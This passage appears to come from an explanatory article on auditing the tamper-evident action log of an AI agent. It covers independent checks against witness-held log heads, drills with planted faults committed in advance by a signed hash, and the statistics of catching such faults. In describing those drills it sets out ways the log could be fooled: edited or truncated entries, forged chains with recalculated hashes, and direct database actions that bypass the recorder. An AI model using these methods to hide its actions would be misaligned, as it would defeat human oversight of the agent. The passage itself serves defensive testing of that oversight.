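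Publishing a log also doesn't ensure that anyone will act on it. Hicks cites research on English local authorities finding that accountability weakened when a duty to publish data replaced formal audits. A company and its customers should agree on who will check the agent's log, how often, and what happens if a check fails. The company's security team can run automatic checks every day, but someone the company can't overrule should regularly repeat them using the log heads held by the witnesses.

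### Rehearsing with planted tampering

Planted faults can test auditors whose work would otherwise be invisible. A third party chooses the faults and lists them with the date of the exercise. It adds a random value to the list, hashes it, and has the witnesses sign the hash before the exercise begins. It reveals the list afterwards. The company can't dismiss a real attack as a drill, because the attack won't be on the list.

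The organiser should plant most faults in copies of the log, since nobody can remove a false entry from the real one without breaking it. One copy might contain an edited entry, another might end too early, and a third might have a valid chain that conflicts with the witnesses' heads. The organiser should recalculate the hashes after some of the edits, as a competent forger would.

Checking whether auditors would notice an action that bypasses the recorder requires a live test. With the company's permission, the organiser can connect directly to the database, create an empty table, and wait to see whether anyone reports it. If nobody does, the auditors probably aren't comparing the agent's log with outside records.

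The exercise also needs innocent faults and undamaged logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues report no false alarms in their tests of the Agent Flight Recorder, but they planted edits, deletions, reorderings and forks, so the tests don't show how an auditor would respond to a flipped bit, an old format or an offline witness. The organiser should record whether the auditors noticed each fault, how long they took, which layer they blamed, and whether they wrongly accused anyone.

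If auditors find all 20 faults planted in a short exercise, they could still be missing as many as 14% of similar faults, at the usual 95% confidence level. They would have to find all of about 300 planted faults to lower that figure to 1%. A company can easily run hundreds of tests on its verification software, but not hundreds of human investigations, so it should save the investigations for cases that require judgement, such as a log that conflicts with the database's records.

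The organiser should also test whether the outside organisations holding the payload copies can recover several old entries without the company's help. If the only decryption keys are in the company's cloud account, the copies won't help the customer in a dispute with the company.
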